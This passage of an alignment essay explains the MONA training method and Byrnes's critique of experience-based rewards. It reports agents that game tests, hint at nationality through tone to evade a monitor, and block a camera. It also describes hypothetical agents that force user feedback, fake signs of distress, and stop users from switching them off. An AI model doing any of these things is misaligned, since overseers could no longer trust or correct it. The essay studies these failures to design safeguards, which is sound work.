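People could reduce this risk before contact ends by fixing the briefing's format, for example by requiring the full sensor record in chronological order. Another commenter on Byrnes's post suggests rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated human understands well enough to rerun the experiments. That would help with honest but difficult plans. It would also reward the AI for persuasive explanations, and the simulated human could rerun experiments only inside the same world model that might be wrong.

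For irreversible actions, it seems sensible to require approval from both versions of the overseer. This would sometimes prevent the robot from doing something good, such as permanently switching off the spoiled freezer, but it could still switch the freezer off temporarily.

### Optimising one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method based on approval. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise

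reward now + expected future rewards

while MONA trains it to maximise

reward now + approval

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer understands how each step helps. During training, a later reward that the overseer didn't foresee does not reinforce the early steps that led to it.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, which requires at least two steps, none of which is enough by itself. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. A MONA agent can therefore still gain by making its current action look better to the overseer than it is.

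The researchers tested MONA in three environments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy learned to write trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less observed reward but did better on tests it never saw. They trained ten policies with each method.

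The second environment was a simulated loan office. The same kind of language model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers generated the data so that the correct label matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality 100% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a policy that used only cash flow could average at most 0.4 points per decision (0.7 − 0.3).

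Ordinary reinforcement learning produced policies that scored above 0.4, even though a monitor penalised any mention of nationality and found almost none. The policies had learned to hint at nationality through tone. One wrote a more doubtful summary for an English applicant than for a Welsh applicant with identical finances. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary policies' scores fell sharply. The MONA policies scored about 0.4 with or without the swap.

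The penalty may not have caused the hinting. In another run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results hardly changed. They suspect that earlier safety training had already made the model reluctant to mention nationality openly.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent gains 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points for each step. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole.

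Suppose that pushing one box in takes 5 steps and the exploit takes 15. The honest run earns 0.95 and the exploit 1.85, so an ordinary agent blocks the camera. A MONA agent compares only its possible next steps. In this environment, approval is the value of continuing with a policy that does the task properly. That policy would need four more steps after a step towards the hole and six after a step towards the camera, so the approvals are 0.96 and 0.94. Subtracting the 0.01 penalty for the step gives totals of 0.95 and 0.93, so the agent heads for the hole.

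When the researchers let the agent optimise over more steps, it became more likely to block the camera. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise they could find a horizon at which it did so without blocking the camera.

MONA does not prevent exploits that fit into one step. In the programming task, the policy could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can detect such exploits more easily than multi-step ones, and advise making steps small enough to evaluate.

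In a 2025 interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, the podcast host Daniel Filan asked why the MONA policy didn't write trivial tests too, since they were correct and should have earned just as much reward. Lindner thought the model that scored the tests probably gave thorough ones slightly higher scores, although its instructions covered only correctness. The researchers hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. MONA's success in this environment may therefore depend partly on the scoring model favouring thorough tests without being instructed to.

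With this method, an agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced Move 37, an unusual move by DeepMind's AlphaGo that surprised experts in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. But they prove that if approval is the value of letting an expert take over after the action, a perfectly optimised MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert. This is better than imitation, which at best equals the expert.

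### When a model supplies the approval

Approval can come from a person, a program or a model, and Farquhar and colleagues rank the possible sources by how much they depend on real or simulated outcomes. From safest to least safe, they are:

1. The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself and approves actions that would help her.
2. She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next.
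3. She asks a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market.
4. She finishes the task in a simulator and scores the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator and she scores the result.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

One version of the loan office used an approval method near the bottom of the list, in which a frozen copy of the model made the decision and approval was based on scoring the result. The policy under training learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen copy responded to the tone. The exploit came back even though the policy optimised only one step.

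A simulated overseer could fit almost anywhere on this list, depending on what the agent asks and tells it. The robot at the polar station could ask what the biologist would think of a plan, which is close to the second option, or run its world model forward to spring and ask whether she would be pleased with what she found, which is close to the fifth. Asking about her reaction in spring brings back the incentive to delete the log, though a good world model makes that question tempting. Telling the simulated biologist everything the agent has learned also moves the design down the list if the briefing includes predicted results.

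Filan says the problem arises when an overseer foresees that an action will earn high reward but not how the agent will earn it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward won't approve the action because of it, and one who foresees both the reward and the exploit behind it will disapprove. Lindner thinks a person who simply thinks a plan through is unlikely to foresee the reward without the method, but he agrees that a prediction market could produce this combination. A simulated overseer seems at least as vulnerable, because a strong world model can predict results in detail while the simulated person understands the methods no better than the real one did.

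Filan also raised an objection that Richard Ngo made in 2020. Suppose an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer approves it because she imagines the finished book selling well, without realising that the book will be propaganda for AI. Lindner accepted that such a strategy could be optimal under MONA, but thought training was much less likely to find it, because each early step would have to look good before the later ones existed.

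*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) is the most direct test of learned approval so far. Heath trained one classifier to predict whether an action was part of the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it was part of the exploit. Approval was the difference between the two probabilities. The first two rows of the table come from the data published with the original work.

| Training method | Used the exploit | Did the task as intended |
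|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The 0.0% in the last row is not very reassuring, because an agent that usually fails at the task has hardly learned to exploit it either. Heath attributes the failures to too little training. The run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Longer training might produce a competent agent, or one that exploits the classifiers' errors.

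One classifier was also trained on examples of the exploit, so somebody had to know about it beforehand. MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't need to recognise an exploit to avoid rewarding it. For an agent that no longer receives human feedback, a more relevant test would use an approval model trained without examples of the exploit, and would train the agent long enough to find that model's mistakes.

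### Rewards that adapt to the user

Some researchers would rather have agents discover strategies that people don't understand. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience. Rewards would come from measurable signals such as heart rate, exam results, profit and energy consumption. A neural network would select and combine the signals to suit the user's goal. If a user asked the agent to improve her fitness, the reward might depend on her heart rate, sleep and steps.

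The user's feedback, such as how satisfied she is, would adjust the network. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimising on two levels, with user feedback as the overall goal and the measured signals as the reward for everyday learning. A small amount of human data could then guide a large amount of autonomous learning.

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that this would fail with a sufficiently capable agent. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. It could also force the user to exercise and stop her from switching the agent off. Making her feedback part of the reward gives the agent a reason to force her to give good feedback.

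Silver suggested in a podcast that an agent told to make paperclips would change course when it noticed that people were distressed. Byrnes replies that an agent could also suppress or fake the signs of distress. He compares the set of possible reward combinations to a snake pit, because a better way of choosing among them doesn't help if every one leads a capable agent to do harm.

The proposal is a sketch, and Byrnes acknowledges that his reading of the two levels may be wrong. He also accepts that developers can currently fix bad behaviour by switching an agent off and changing its reward, but his argument is about agents that could foresee this and plan around it.

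Losing contact with the user prevents the correction even when the agent is much less capable. Suppose the fitness reward is 1 point per 1,000 steps plus 1 point per hour of sleep. A day with 8,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep earns 16 points. A day when the paint shaker registers 100,000 steps earns 100 points, even with no sleep. If the user were still in contact, she would complain, and the network would learn to give steps less weight. Without her feedback, the weight stays the same, so the agent can keep earning those points without deceiving anyone.

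Unlike a frozen reward model, a heart-rate sensor can show that an exercise plan has stopped working, but not that the user now cares more about learning Spanish. A simulated user could supply some of the missing feedback and would probably object to the paint shaker. But the agent would then earn the most reward from exploits the simulated user didn't object to.

Shortening the agent's horizon, as MONA does, would give it less incentive to pursue elaborate schemes. Byrnes considers that too limiting for the most capable agents, since long-term planning is much of what Silver and Sutton hope to gain. But a robot that only has to keep some freezers running until spring has little need for strategies its overseer couldn't have understood, so a short horizon would limit it very little.
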